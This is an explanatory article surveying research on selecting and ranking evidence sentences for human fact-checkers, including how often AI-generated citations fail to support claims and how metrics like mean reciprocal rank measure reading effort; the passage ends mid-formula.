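# Choosing evidence for human fact-checkers with language models, and how reading effort limits verification

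## What does checking a claim against evidence involve, and why is reading the bottleneck?

Fact-checking means comparing a statement with sources to decide whether it is true. Journalists do it professionally, mostly with statements by politicians and social media users. Now that chatbots and AI search engines attach citations to their answers, anyone who uses them faces a smaller version of the same job, which is to decide whether the linked page supports the sentence that cites it. Researchers call the statement being checked the claim, and they usually split the evidence into single sentences.

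Software now does much of this work, including giving the verdict. But a person who wants to see the grounds for a verdict still has to read the evidence, and reading is slow. Researchers have therefore begun to study which sentences to show readers, and in what order, so that readers can stop early without making the verdict worse.

### From documents to a verdict

Checking a claim usually involves finding documents that may bear on it, picking out the relevant sentences, and reaching a verdict. In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built a system that does this, along with a collection of 185,445 short claims, which annotators made by extracting facts from Wikipedia and altering many of them. Each claim is labelled "supported", "refuted", or "not enough information". *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) still describes a retriever that fetches documents and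 a verifier that chooses among the same three labels. *OpenFC* (2026) adds a fourth label, "conflicting evidence", for cases where credible sources disagree about the core of the claim.

In *OpenFC*, the label "not enough information" covers claims that are too vague, claims for which no reliable evidence turns up, and evidence too indirect for a firm conclusion. Readers can easily mistake it for a weaker form of "false". Thorne and colleagues required explicit evidence before their annotators could mark a claim as refuted. For example, a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, because a person can hold two citizenships, but a report that Canada had denied her citizenship would.

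When Thorne and colleagues replaced the parts of the 2018 system one at a time with the annotators' own answers, they found that the middle step, picking the sentences, was harder than finding the documents or judging the result. One reason is that decisive evidence may share few words with the claim. In their example, a sentence calling Kauai the oldest Hawaiian island refutes the claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai" without mentioning Fiji. The system reached the right verdict on 50.91% of test claims, but on only 31.87% when "supported" and "refuted" verdicts also had to come with the correct sentences. Software has improved greatly since then, but the distinction still matters because a human checker can't use the wrong sentences to confirm a right verdict.

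Newsrooms need more than three steps. The CheckThat! lab, which runs shared tasks for builders of fact-checking software, starts with detecting claims worth checking and looking for existing fact-checks of them, and ends with explaining the verdict. According to *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), the organisers added a further step for 2026, writing a full fact-checking article with citations.

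### The album *Telos*

*User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (Alt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the choice of evidence sentences with the claim that *Telos* was an album by a band that formed in New York City. Sentence 1 of the available evidence identifies *Telos* as an album by the band Forevermore, and sentence 3 says that Forevermore formed in Indianapolis. A reader needs both to refute the claim, because sentence 1 doesn't say where the band formed and sentence 3 doesn't connect Forevermore to *Telos*. Sentence 5 conveys the same information as sentence 1, so sentences 3 and 5 would also be enough.

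This example illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. All the available sentences are candidate sentences. A sufficient set is any group of them that settles whether the claim is supported or refuted. Sentences 1, 3 and 5 form a sufficient set, but it includes one more sentence than necessary. A minimal sufficient set is the smallest available for the claim. Sentences 1 and 3 form one, and so do sentences 3 and 5. Sentences 1 and 3 are complementary because each supplies a part of the proof that the other lacks. Sentences 1 and 5 are redundant because someone who has read one gains nothing from the other.

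Redundancy therefore depends on what the reader has already seen. Sentence 5 is redundant after sentence 1 but indispensable without it, so a program that scores each sentence in isolation cannot determine whether sentence 5 is needed. "Settles" is also not a perfectly precise term. The refutation of the *Telos* claim assumes that a band forms in only one city, and a checker as strict as the one in the Shakira example might want that stated.

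Both complications are common enough to matter. In *FEVER*, 16.82% of claims require combining several sentences, and 12.15% require evidence from more than one Wikipedia page. At the other extreme, an expert annotator told to find every usable sentence for the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor" added 34, mostly film listings.

### The software that picks the sentences

Alt and colleagues compare four kinds of model for this job.

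A text embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes from a piece of text. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions, so a program can score a candidate sentence by the cosine of the angle between its embedding and the claim's, with 1 as the closest match. This takes little compute, but a sentence can be close in meaning to the claim without proving it.

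A natural language inference (NLI) model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In fact-checking, the first text is the candidate sentence and the second is the claim. These models typically learn from single-sentence evidence, so they are better suited to claims that one sentence can settle than to *Telos*.

A reranker improves the order of a list that a faster method has fetched. The reranker in this comparison considers up to twenty sentences together, whereas the NLI model scores each one separately.

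A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, then trained further to follow written instructions. A program can give it the claim and all the candidates at once and instruct it to rank the candidates, without any special training for the task.

### Two people with the same problem

A professional fact-checker starts with somebody else's claim and often has no sources. They need to search widely, weigh sources that disagree, and reach a verdict whose grounds other people can retrace. In *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025), an expert fact-checker wants to be able to "verify everything by consulting the listed sources". Fact-checkers also have limited capacity. For *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024), researchers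 searched Google for credible fact-checks of 135 narratives from the 2022 US election season and found them for only 63.

The reader of an AI answer with citations has the narrower task of checking whether the sources support its claims. A supported claim may still be false, because the source may be wrong or out of date, and an unsupported claim may still be true. This reader most needs the exact passage in the source, because a link to a long document still leaves them to search for it, which is most of the work.

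An answer also contains more claims than it seems to. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) lays out eight steps for checking and correcting an answer: split it into single claims, reword each claim so that it stands alone, set aside opinions, collect evidence, judge whether each piece supports or refutes the claim, decide whether the claim needs correcting, correct it, and reassemble the answer. Its 94 ChatGPT answers yielded 678 claims, about seven each. Its labels for evidence include partial support, which three-label schemes leave out. For example, a source that names Elon Musk as the chief executive of SpaceX supports only part of the claim that he is its founder, chief executive and chief engineer.

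Alt and colleagues treat the two settings as one problem once the candidate sentences are available. That seems right for the reading, but it leaves out the fact-checker's search, which can fail before any reading starts.

### How often citations fall short

Readers still need to check claims against the cited evidence because AI systems do not cite reliably. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations, then fetched each cited page and had a language model judge whether it supported the text. For the 11 proprietary models, over 94% of links worked and over 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the share of citations that supported the facts attached to them ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The lowest share among all 14 models, including the three open ones, was 24%.

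Two of the scoring rules could understate citation support. A citation at the end of a passage counted for all the uncited sentences before it, which the writer may not have intended. The judge also scored each citation separately, so a sentence that needs two sources to prove it, as with *Telos*, could fail on both. Another rule could overstate support, because a fact passed if it was merely consistent with the source. These rules less easily explain the trend within single models. As Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, citation support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

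Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three open-source systems that led a public ranking for such reports in May 2026. Among sentences that needed a citation, 58.7% had adequate support in the best system, 28.5% in the next and 7.1% in the third, which runs on a much smaller model. The sample was only 20 research questions. In the best system, roughly 70% of the faults were citation errors, where the statement had a basis in what the system had gathered but the citation was missing or incomplete. In the third system, most of the faults were invented statements.

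Newer models show the same pattern under easier conditions. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the relevant sections of clinical guidelines and asked for a word-for-word quote with every claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied a genuine quote for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1%. The best models' quotes fully supported 72 to 78%. In a typical failure, an answer about aspirin in pregnancy gave the dose, the purpose and a start at 12 weeks, but the quote covered only the dose and the purpose. When another model searched the same sections for the missing support, the figure for Claude Opus 5 rose to 85.1%. The missing evidence was therefore usually in the text the model had been given, but the model did not quote it for the reader.

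Answers can also become more accurate while their citations get worse. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, reports a test by the start-up Oumi on 4,326 searches. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the accuracy of Google's AI summaries rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%. Google disputes the test, saying the question set contains errors and does not resemble real searches.

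### Where the time goes

A second model could do the checking. In a sample of 70 cases, the automated judge that Zhang and colleagues used agreed with each of two human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Using such a judge is the only practical way to monitor thousands of citations. But a reader who accepts its verdict is trusting the second model instead of the first, and a fact-checker who has to publish reasons cannot rely on the verdict alone.

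Checking by hand is slow. Wang and colleagues report that it takes about an hour and a half for a 120-word answer and more than four hours for a 400-word answer. A tool that split the text into claims and fetched evidence in advance cut this to between 15 and 30 minutes for an answer of 50 to 150 words. Hirsch and colleagues' annotators took about 10 minutes per sentence, though they also had to diagnose the type of error, which an ordinary reader would not. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people checked a data-driven article with AI tools available; their sessions averaged 24.3 minutes and 6.0 verdicts, or roughly four minutes per verdict.

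None of these figures separates reading from searching and thinking. Wang and colleagues found that the five automatically fetched passages were not enough for 222 of 661 claims, so the annotators had to search for evidence themselves. Search was still a bottleneck for that third of claims. For the rest, the annotators already had the evidence on screen and only had to read and judge it.

Alt and colleagues took 1,000 claims from three collections and compared the number of candidate sentences for each claim with the size of the smallest set sufficient to check it. Their FEVER claims have 12.8 candidates on average, of which 1.3 suffice. The figures are 34.0 and 2.8 for HoVer, whose claims combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and 41.8 and 2.0 for WiCE, which pairs real Wikipedia sentences with evidence from the wider web. A reader who knew in advance which sentences mattered could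 skip about nine in ten of the FEVER candidates and a larger share in the other two collections.

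## Why not show the reader only the smallest set of sentences that settles the claim?

Evidence selection means showing the reader only the sentences that settle a claim, perhaps two out of forty, and withholding the rest. Alt and colleagues say earlier research concentrated on this approach. Selectors make mistakes, so one that keeps very few sentences will sometimes drop a sentence the reader needs. Keeping more sentences usually avoids this, but leaves so much to read that the reader saves little time.

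Researchers measure the two mistakes with precision and recall. Precision is the share of the selected sentences that the reader needs, and recall is the share of the needed sentences that the selector includes. If the reader needs sentences 1 and 3 in the *Telos* example, a selector that returns only sentence 1 has perfect precision and a recall of one half. A selector that returns sentences 1 to 5 has perfect recall and a precision of two fifths.

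With a recall of one half, though, the reader may be unable to judge the claim at all. Someone who knows only that *Telos* is by Forevermore can't refute it. In *CURATOR*, Dasgupta, Parikh and Gangadharaiah (2026) therefore also counted how often a selector delivered all the needed evidence. They used 6,808 claims from FEVEROUS, a collection whose evidence includes table cells as well as sentences. On average, a claim has 343 candidate pieces of evidence, of which about four are needed. Their selector scores all the candidates and fills a fixed budget with the best ones. The budget is measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and 128 tokens is a little under 100 English words.

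| Budget | Needed pieces included | Claims with every needed piece |
|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 50.4% | 26.8% |
| 512 tokens | 84.7% | 70.4% |
| 2,048 tokens | 96.2% | 90.4% |

At the middle budget, the selector includes 85% of the needed evidence, but three claims in ten still lack some of it. The largest budget closes most of that gap, but the reader has to get through roughly 1,500 words for about four relevant pieces. That is little reading for a language model, the reader Dasgupta and colleagues had in mind, but a lot for a person. The last column may be slightly too strict, because it requires every annotated piece even if a claim has alternative proofs. But the test also guaranteed that the right pages were among the candidates, which a real search can't do.

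### Searching for the smallest group

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) addressed the strict version of the task in *Minimal Evidence Group Identification for Claim Verification*. They call a minimal sufficient set a minimal evidence group.

Their method uses a language model to label a group of sentences as giving the claim full support, partial support or no support. They set contradictions aside, so the *Telos* example needs a claim that the evidence supports, say that *Telos* was an album by a band that formed in Indianapolis. The search starts with single sentences. Sentences 1, 3 and 5 should each be labeled "partial support", and the program discards any sentence labeled "no support". It then merges the partial ones into pairs. Before testing a pair, it prompts the model to judge whether the two sentences are redundant, which should rule out the pair of 1 and 5. The remaining pairs, 1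 with 3 and 3 with 5, both give full support, so the search stops and returns them. If neither had given full support, the program would have tested groups of three.

The pruning follows from the definition of a minimal group. Adding to a group that already proves the claim makes it longer than necessary, and a sentence that proves no part of the claim can't belong to a minimal group. But discarding sentences is safe only if the labels are right, and the model did worst on the partial support label. On SciFact, a collection of biomedical claims, it recognised fewer than one in ten of the 42 partially supporting groups in the test, compared with 61% on WiCE. Sentence 3, for example, doesn't mention *Telos*, so a model given it alone could reasonably label it irrelevant, and the search would then never find the proof.

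### Why the search can become expensive

Even with perfect labels, finding the smallest set of sentences can be slow, because the problem is at least as hard as set cover. In set cover, the task is to take a list of items and several collections, each containing some of the items, and find the fewest collections that together contain every item. If a claim breaks down into small facts and each candidate sentence proves some of them, then finding the fewest sentences that prove the whole claim is a set cover problem, with the facts as items and the sentences as collections.

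Li and colleagues use this match to show that the problem is NP-hard. One can rewrite any set cover problem as an evidence problem, with the items as facts and the collections as sentences, so a fast general method for finding minimal evidence groups would also solve set cover. Set cover is NP-complete, and no known method solves every case without becoming impractically slow as the problem grows. Fast methods can come reasonably close to the best answer, but they require tracking which facts remain unproved, which Li and colleagues found models had trouble doing.

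An average HoVer claim has 34 candidate sentences, which form 561 pairs and 5,984 triples. Testing every set of up to three sentences takes 6,579 checks, or almost two hours if the checks run one after another at one second each. Allowing sets of four raises the total to 52,955, and roughly one in eight of the claims that Alt and colleagues collected needs four sentences or more. Pruning reduces the number of combinations to test. If only five of the 34 sentences get the label "partial support", they form 10 pairs and 10 triples, and the total for sets of up to three falls to 54 checks, plus those for redundancy.

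Li and colleagues still consider the worst-case running time too long for a production system and recommend the method for building datasets. For claims of this size, wrong labels seem to be a more serious problem than running time, because more computing power would not correct them.

### What strictness gains and loses

For comparison, Li and colleagues gave PaLM-2L, a Google language model from 2023, the claim and all the candidate sentences at once and asked for the best minimal group. They counted a group as correct only if it exactly matched one that human annotators had chosen. This direct prompting reached a precision of 0.456 on WiCE and 0.243 on SciFact. The step-by-step search reached 0.640 and 0.591 with the same model.

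Much of the gain came before any merging. A simpler version that only labelled single sentences reached 0.568 and 0.479. It returned either one sentence that proved the claim alone or all the partially supporting sentences together. In the WiCE test, the smallest group of sentences that annotators had chosen for a claim averaged only 1.31 sentences, so there was little to merge.

The search also returned far fewer sentences than direct prompting. On WiCE, it returned 1.29 per claim, down from 6.81. When Li and colleagues gave credit for individual correct sentences, the search raised precision from 0.176 to 0.809 but lowered recall from 0.522 to 0.423. On SciFact, recall fell from 0.652 to 0.352. To save time on WiCE, the program first removed every sentence that shared no word stem with the claim. This crude filter eliminated 55.6% of the candidates but also affected 6.7% of the annotators'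 groups.

These scores measure agreement with annotators, which is not quite the same as correctness. Li and colleagues warn that people are good at finding one convincing group of sentences but rarely find all of them, so a selector can lose points for choosing a valid group that no annotator listed. People also tend to add sentences for context, which makes their groups larger than necessary.

The idea of a sufficient set can be loose, as one of the claims used by Alt and colleagues shows. The claim is that one of a man's tasks was to prepare for the return of compulsory national service, under a scheme enacted in 1951 and in force until 1959. The annotations list three sufficient sets. The first pairs a sentence about the National Service Act of 1951 with one about the Cabinet's decision in 1959 to end the call-ups. The second replaces the sentence about the Act with one about the first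 call-up notice, and the third has three sentences. But the first set doesn't identify the man or his tasks, so a careful reader might not accept it as sufficient.

### LAQuer, a selector for AI answers

Someone reading an AI answer often wants to check one detail rather than a whole sentence. *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025), short for "localized attribution queries", lets the reader highlight some words in the answer, such as "They deserve to know what they are eating". A language model rewrites the highlighted words as a statement that makes sense on its own, here replacing "They" with "consumers". A model is then prompted to copy out the source passages that support the statement.

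Models don't always copy accurately, so the program searches the sources for each passage, allowing small differences. If it finds no match, it repeats the prompt up to five times. If there is still no match, it uses the citation that came with the answer or, if there was none, the full source documents.

For summaries of several documents, the selector cut the text to be read from about 1,682 words to 32, not counting common words such as "the", but it also removed much of the evidence. Hirsch and colleagues checked small samples by hand, using 20 examples per condition. They found that the full sources supported 91.5% of the statements in the summaries, while the selected passages supported only 39.0%. For long answers to questions, support fell from 90.9% to 59.5%.

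The missing part was often the wider context. In one case, the selected passages covered the issues raised at Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation hearings but didn't mention that the hearings were for the Supreme Court. A reader who already knew that would hardly notice, so the strict scoring may overstate the practical loss.

Alt and colleagues adapted this selector to return whole sentences and compared it with ranking in a test with human readers. Whole sentences carry more context than fragments, so the adapted version probably loses less than these figures suggest.

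### Letting a model decide when to stop

Much of the selection work from 2026 chooses text for a language model to read, often to answer a question rather than check a claim. In *OptiSet*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that taking the few most relevant passages tends to include duplicates and miss passages that are useful only in combination. Twenty documents allow more than a million possible sets, so instead of testing them all, a language model splits the question into sub-questions, picks passages for each, and then picks again from the pooled result. The trained version used between 2.3 and 2.7 passages per question, while the methods it was compared with used three, and its answers were about as accurate or slightly better. *QUBO-Optimized Evidence Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering with Unconventional Solvers* (2026) is closer to set cover. It breaks a question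 into information requirements and chooses passages by optimisation, weighing how well a subset covers the requirements against its redundancy and size.

Considering the candidates together can be slow or make the model less accurate. In a question-answering test by Dasgupta and colleagues, a model took 20 seconds per question to judge each piece separately with all the others in view. Scoring all the pieces in one pass took less than a second, but without special training the model became worse at telling evidence from distractors as the number of candidates grew.

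*MiniVer-V* (Chen, Kong and Cai, 2026) uses selection to fact-check claims about 195 short videos. The evidence consists of descriptions of video frames, transcript segments and web search results, about 28 pieces per video. A model rates each piece for relevance, and the program keeps at most ten. It adds these one at a time until the model judges the evidence sufficient with a confidence of at least 0.8. If the pieces run out first, the verdict is "insufficient". Otherwise, the program tries removing each piece and discards it if the remaining evidence is still sufficient. This takes about twenty checks at most, far fewer than an exhaustive search, but it doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set.

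With Claude Sonnet 4, the selector used 4.5 pieces per video and scored 0.510 on macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the three verdicts and averages the results. The same model scored 0.518 with the full 27.7 pieces. Fixed selections of the top three, five or seven pieces all scored below 0.47, but with so few videos, that difference could be due to chance. Both the selective and full versions got the verdict wrong on more than four in ten videos. Some of the web results may have been published fact-checks of the same claim, in which case a single piece could reveal the verdict.

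The most common error was stopping too soon. In 36 of the 89 videos with wrong verdicts, annotators judged the evidence insufficient, but the system gave a verdict after the model had accepted a small set as enough. How often this happens depends on the model. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, ended with a single piece of evidence for 60% of the videos, compared with 17% for Claude. Sets chosen by human annotators averaged 3.74 pieces.

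Automated systems can also wrongly classify sufficient evidence as insufficient. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) traces the evidence through a fact-checking system that gives a model at most eight passages for the verdict. In one test, the system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence did settle. For 33 of them, the selected passages included the complete evidence. The model itself abstained in 15 of these cases, and automatic validation rules overturned its verdict in the other 18. The system also selects again whenever a search finds new passages, and because of the eight-passage limit, a new passage can displace one that the proof needs.

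### Ordering the sentences instead

All these selectors must determine how much evidence is enough before the reader has seen any of it. Alt and colleagues propose evidence ranking, which leaves that decision to the reader. The program puts all the candidate sentences in order, and the reader works down the list until satisfied. This can be a small technical change. The CURATOR selector, for example, already ranks its candidates before cutting the list off at the budget, so removing the cutoff would give the full ranking.

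Ranking all the sentences instead of selecting a few reduces the harm from mistakes. Suppose a program ranks sentence 1 of the *Telos* evidence first but sentence 3 only fifth. A reader who sees only the top three can't refute the claim, or tell whether the sources lack the answer or the program left it out. With the full ranking, the reader can still refute the claim after reading five sentences instead of two.

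Readers also differ in how much proof they want. Someone who doubts that the two sentences about national service are enough can read the next sentence. When a claim has several sufficient sets, it doesn't matter which comes first, as long as one is near the top.

*OptiSet*'s criticism of duplicates also applies to rankings, since a ranking might place sentence 5 right after sentence 1. Incremental ranking can reduce this repetition by choosing each sentence based on those already chosen.

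A ranked list doesn't show readers where to stop, so they have to judge after every sentence whether the evidence suffices. A reader who receives only two selected sentences can assume that those are enough, though that assumption may be wrong. Ranking adds the most reading when no sufficient set exists. The selector of Chen and colleagues stops after ten pieces at most and reports that the evidence is insufficient, whereas a reader with a ranked list might go through all 34 sentences before concluding the same. A designer could mark the point where a model predicts that the evidence is sufficient and leave the remaining sentences below it. Readers who trusted the mark would stop too early whenever the model placed it too early, but anyone who kept reading could still find the missing sentence.

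## How can a reader's effort be measured?

A ranked list saves reading only if the decisive sentences come near the top. To compare rankings, researchers need to measure how far down the list a reader has to go. Alt and colleagues do this by simulating a reader who reads the sentences in order from the top and stops as soon as those read so far settle the claim. Unlike this simulated reader, a real one may not always recognise when the claim is settled.

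### From a stopping point to a score

The position where the simulated reader stops is the minimal sufficient rank (MSR). For a ranking P of the candidate sentences and a claim c,

MSR(P, c) = the smallest i for which the first i sentences of P include a sufficient set for c.

In the formal definition, a set of sentences is sufficient if it implies the claim or its negation. In practice, the program only checks whether the first i sentences include every sentence in a set that human annotators marked as sufficient.

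An MSR of 3 is perfect for a claim that needs three sentences and poor for a claim that needs one. Alt and colleagues therefore compare it with the ideal minimal sufficient rank (IMSR), the lowest MSR that any ordering of the same candidates could reach. This is simply the size of the minimal sufficient set, because the best ordering puts that set first. The score for one ranking is the reciprocal rank:

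reciprocal rank = 1 / (MSR − IMSR + 1)

The difference between MSR and IMSR is the number of extra sentences the reader reads. A claim scores 1 if there are no extra sentences, 1/2 if there is one, 1/3 if there are two, and so on. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of these scores over all claims.

If a program leaves the *Telos* sentences in their original order, the reader can refute the claim after sentence 3, so the MSR is 3. Two sentences would have been enough, so the IMSR is 2 and the score is 1 / (3 − 2 + 1) = 0.5. Inverting the formula gives 1/0.5 − 1 = 1 extra sentence, in this case sentence 2.

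The success rate is stricter. It is the share of rankings for which MSR equals IMSR, so the *Telos* ranking counts as a failure, just like one that puts sentence 3 last.

Neither score accounts for the minimum reading needed to check a claim. A ranking scores 0.5 whether someone has to read two sentences when one would be enough or seven when six would be enough.

### Why an MRR of 0.75 does not mean a third of a sentence

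The best rankings in Alt and colleagues' main comparison have an MRR of 0.75. Inverting a reciprocal rank gives the number of extra sentences a reader goes through for a single ranking, but not for an average of many, so this MRR doesn't imply that readers go through 1/0.75 − 1 = 0.33 extra sentences per claim. The made-up example below shows three programs that each rank the evidence for four claims, each of which needs one sentence of evidence.

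| Program | MSR for the four claims | MRR | Extra sentences if one inverts the MRR | True average of extra sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0.750 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 10 | 0.775 | 0.29 | 2.25 |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 40 | 0.756 | 0.32 | 9.75 |

Program C has a higher MRR than program A, although its readers go through almost twenty times as many unnecessary sentences. The only difference between B and C is that the last claim takes 30 more sentences, and this lowers the MRR by less than 0.02.

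The reason is the shape of the curve 1/(x + 1), where x is the number of extra sentences. It drops steeply at first and then flattens out, so the first extra sentence costs half a point and the tenth about a hundredth. Jensen's inequality, a general result about curves that bend this way, implies that the average of the scores is at least as high as the score of the average:

MRR ≥ 1 / (average extra sentences + 1), and therefore average extra sentences ≥ 1/MRR − 1.

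The figure of 0.33 is only a lower bound. The average would equal it only if every claim took a third of an extra sentence, which is impossible because readers are counted as reading whole sentences. With whole sentences, the lowest average compatible with an MRR of 0.75 is 0.5, as for program A. Only the length of the lists limits how high the average can be.

The success rate helps to narrow this down. If 63% of rankings are perfect, roughly the rate of the best methods, they contribute 0.63 to the MRR of 0.75. The other 37% must then have an average reciprocal rank of about 0.32, which means reading at least two extra sentences on average. Over all claims, that comes to at least three quarters of an extra sentence. The average could be much higher with the same two scores, so measuring the reading load requires the average number of extra sentences and, preferably, the spread. Alt and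 colleagues also plot how many claims become verifiable after each number of sentences, which shows the long searches.

### A third score, for the order as a whole

Alt and colleagues adapt one more measure from search engine research, normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). It gives credit for each useful sentence and less credit the lower the sentence stands. The program cuts the list off at the MSR, finds the smallest sufficient set among the sentences that remain, and treats only the members of that set as relevant. It then computes

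DCG = the sum of 1 / log₂(i + 1) over the positions i of the relevant sentences,

and divides by the DCG of the ideal order, with the relevant sentences at the top. In the *Telos* ranking, the relevant sentences are in positions 1 and 3, so the DCG is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The ideal is 1 + 0.63, and the NDCG is 0.92.

That score is lenient, given that the reader has to read three sentences instead of two. If sentence 3 were ranked fifteenth, the NDCG would still be 0.77, while the reciprocal rank would be 0.07.

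The formula has two further quirks. The claim about national service from the previous section has two sufficient sets of two sentences and one of three. A ranking that starts with the set of three gets a perfect NDCG, because no smaller set is complete by then, but the reader has read one more sentence than necessary. If a program ranks the *Telos* sentences in the order 1, 5, 3, the first three places contain two equally small sufficient sets. The NDCG is 0.92 or 0.69 depending on which set counts as relevant, and the definition doesn't specify which to use. Alt and colleagues treat MRR as their main measure and report NDCG for completeness, which seems right if the aim is to measure effort.

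### The 1,000 claims

Scores like these require claims for which somebody has already marked the sufficient sets. Alt and colleagues sampled theirs from FEVER, HoVer and WiCE.

| | FEVER | HoVer | WiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 400 | 400 | 200 |
| Candidate sentences per claim | 12.8 | 34.0 | 41.8 |
| Sufficient sets per claim | 2.1 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| Sentences in the minimal sufficient set | 1.3 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

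Thorne and colleagues took the source sentences for FEVER's claims from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. Annotators altered claims by, for example, negating them or replacing a name. In a separate step, annotators who didn't know the original sentence looked for evidence and recorded the sentences that settled each claim.

To build *HoVer*, Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020) paid workers to write claims based on questions and answers from HotpotQA, where each question requires two Wikipedia articles. Other workers then replaced a name in the claim with a description taken from another article. For example, a claim that the racing driver Patrick Carpentier drives a Ford Fusion became a claim about "the Rookie of The Year in the 1997 CART season", so the reader also has to find out who that was. Some claims require four articles. Finally, workers and software altered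 many claims so that the evidence no longer supported them.

*WiCE* is the only one of the three datasets whose claims were not written for the dataset. Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to split each Wikipedia sentence into an average of three subclaims. Annotators then marked the sentences in the cited web articles that supported each subclaim. Kamoi and colleagues discarded sentences that did not split, that split into more than six parts, or that a weaker model could easily confirm. Only 16.3% of the original sentences remained, so the claims in WiCE are harder to verify than an average cited sentence in Wikipedia. The source texts in the full collection averaged 119.5 sentences, almost three times the figure in the table, which covers only the 200 claims that Alt and colleagues use.

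Alt and colleagues chose the sample for variety. About a third of the claims need one sentence, another third need two, a fifth need three, and the rest need more. The average score on the benchmark depends on this mix, so the same program would probably score higher where most claims need only one sentence.

MSR is undefined for a claim that the candidates cannot settle, so Alt and colleagues left out the FEVER claims labelled "not enough information". Such claims are harder to exclude from the other collections. HoVer has a single label, "not supported", for refuted and undecidable claims, because annotators could not reliably tell them apart. When another annotator relabelled 100 claims, 63% of the labels matched with three categories and 90% with two. The distinction is difficult because one fact may not rule out another. For example, if one of Christian Bale's 2010 films had an English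 director, a second could still have had an American one. In WiCE, 54.7% of the claims in the development set are only partly supported by their sources, and Alt and colleagues include such cases. For those claims, a "sufficient" set can only be one that shows as much as the sources allow.

Incomplete annotations can lower a selector's score for a valid choice and can also make the MSR too high. Thorne and colleagues' regular annotators recorded only 72.36% of the evidence that experts with no suggested time limit found. If a ranking puts a valid but unrecorded sentence first and a recorded one second, its score falls from 1 to 0.5, although the reader could have stopped after the first. The MSR can also be too low, because some annotated sets do not quite prove the verdict. Such sets were most of the mistakes found in a check of 227 FEVER claims. Alt and colleagues built the WiCE sets from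 one supporting sentence per subclaim, so a set is too small whenever a subclaim needs two. However, they inspected random samples from all three collections and judged the sets to be sufficient and complete, so such errors may be rare in the benchmark.

### Older measures of effort

Researchers who study search engines have tried to measure the user's effort for more than half a century. Cooper (1968), in *Expected search length*, proposed counting the irrelevant documents a person must go through before finding as many relevant ones as they want. If the first four results are irrelevant, relevant, irrelevant and relevant, a person who wants two relevant documents must go through two irrelevant ones, so the search length is 2.

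Programs often give several documents the same score, and their order is then arbitrary. The textbook chapter *Evaluation* gives the formula for this case:

expected search length = j + i × s / (r + 1)

Here j is the number of irrelevant documents ranked above the tied group in which the search ends. That group contains i irrelevant and r relevant documents, and the person still needs s of the relevant ones. With j = 3, i = 3, r = 2 and s = 1, the expected search length is 4.

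Cooper then compared the result with a search in random order, a baseline that MRR lacks. For a HoVer claim with 34 candidates, three of them necessary, a reader working in random order would go through 3 × 31 / 4, or about 23, unnecessary sentences. A ranking that leaves only one unnecessary sentence to read cuts the wasted reading by 96%. Cooper's method also uses the plain average over all searches, which is lowest exactly when the total search length is lowest. It would put program A from the example above first and program C last.

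Expected search length doesn't account for whether pieces of evidence complement each other. Someone who wants two relevant sentences about *Telos* would have them after reading sentences 1 and 5, even though these repeat each other and settle nothing. Cooper's separate idea of a "minimal premiss set" fills this gap. It is a group of stored sentences from which a statement follows, but no longer follows if any one of them is missing. A minimal sufficient set is similar, but it must also be the smallest available. All three sets for the national service claim could be minimal premiss sets, but only two are small enough to be minimal sufficient sets. The chapter treats the idea as speculation, because nobody had yet built a system that could find minimal premiss sets.

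Chapelle and colleagues introduced expected reciprocal rank in *Expected reciprocal rank for graded relevance* (2009). Their simulated user reads down a ranked list and, at each document, has some chance of being satisfied and stopping. The score is the sum, over all positions r, of 1/r times the probability of stopping there. A document therefore adds less if those above it have probably satisfied the user. If each document has an 80% chance of satisfying whoever reaches it, the second adds 0.2 × 0.8 / 2 = 0.08. If the first has only a 10% chance, the second adds 0.36. In tests on the logs of a commercial search engine, the measure matched users' clicks better than other scores based on human ratings.

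The usual form of expected reciprocal rank assumes that a single document can satisfy the user, so it can't represent the *Telos* evidence, where neither sentence is enough alone. If the chance of stopping is instead zero until the evidence is sufficient and one at that point, the score becomes 1/MSR. Alt and colleagues' reciprocal rank differs from 1/MSR only by the adjustment for IMSR. Averages of either score can mislead in the same way.

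Users also give up partway through a list of documents. Rank-biased precision, one of the measures covered in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023), assumes that users go on from each document to the next with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.9, about 81% of users reach the third document and 14% reach the twentieth.

In 2012, Smucker and Clarke objected that such measures assume every document takes equally long to assess, when in reality length, duplicates and summaries all affect the time. Their time-biased gain replaces positions with seconds:

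time-biased gain = the sum of g(k) × D(T(k)) over all positions k

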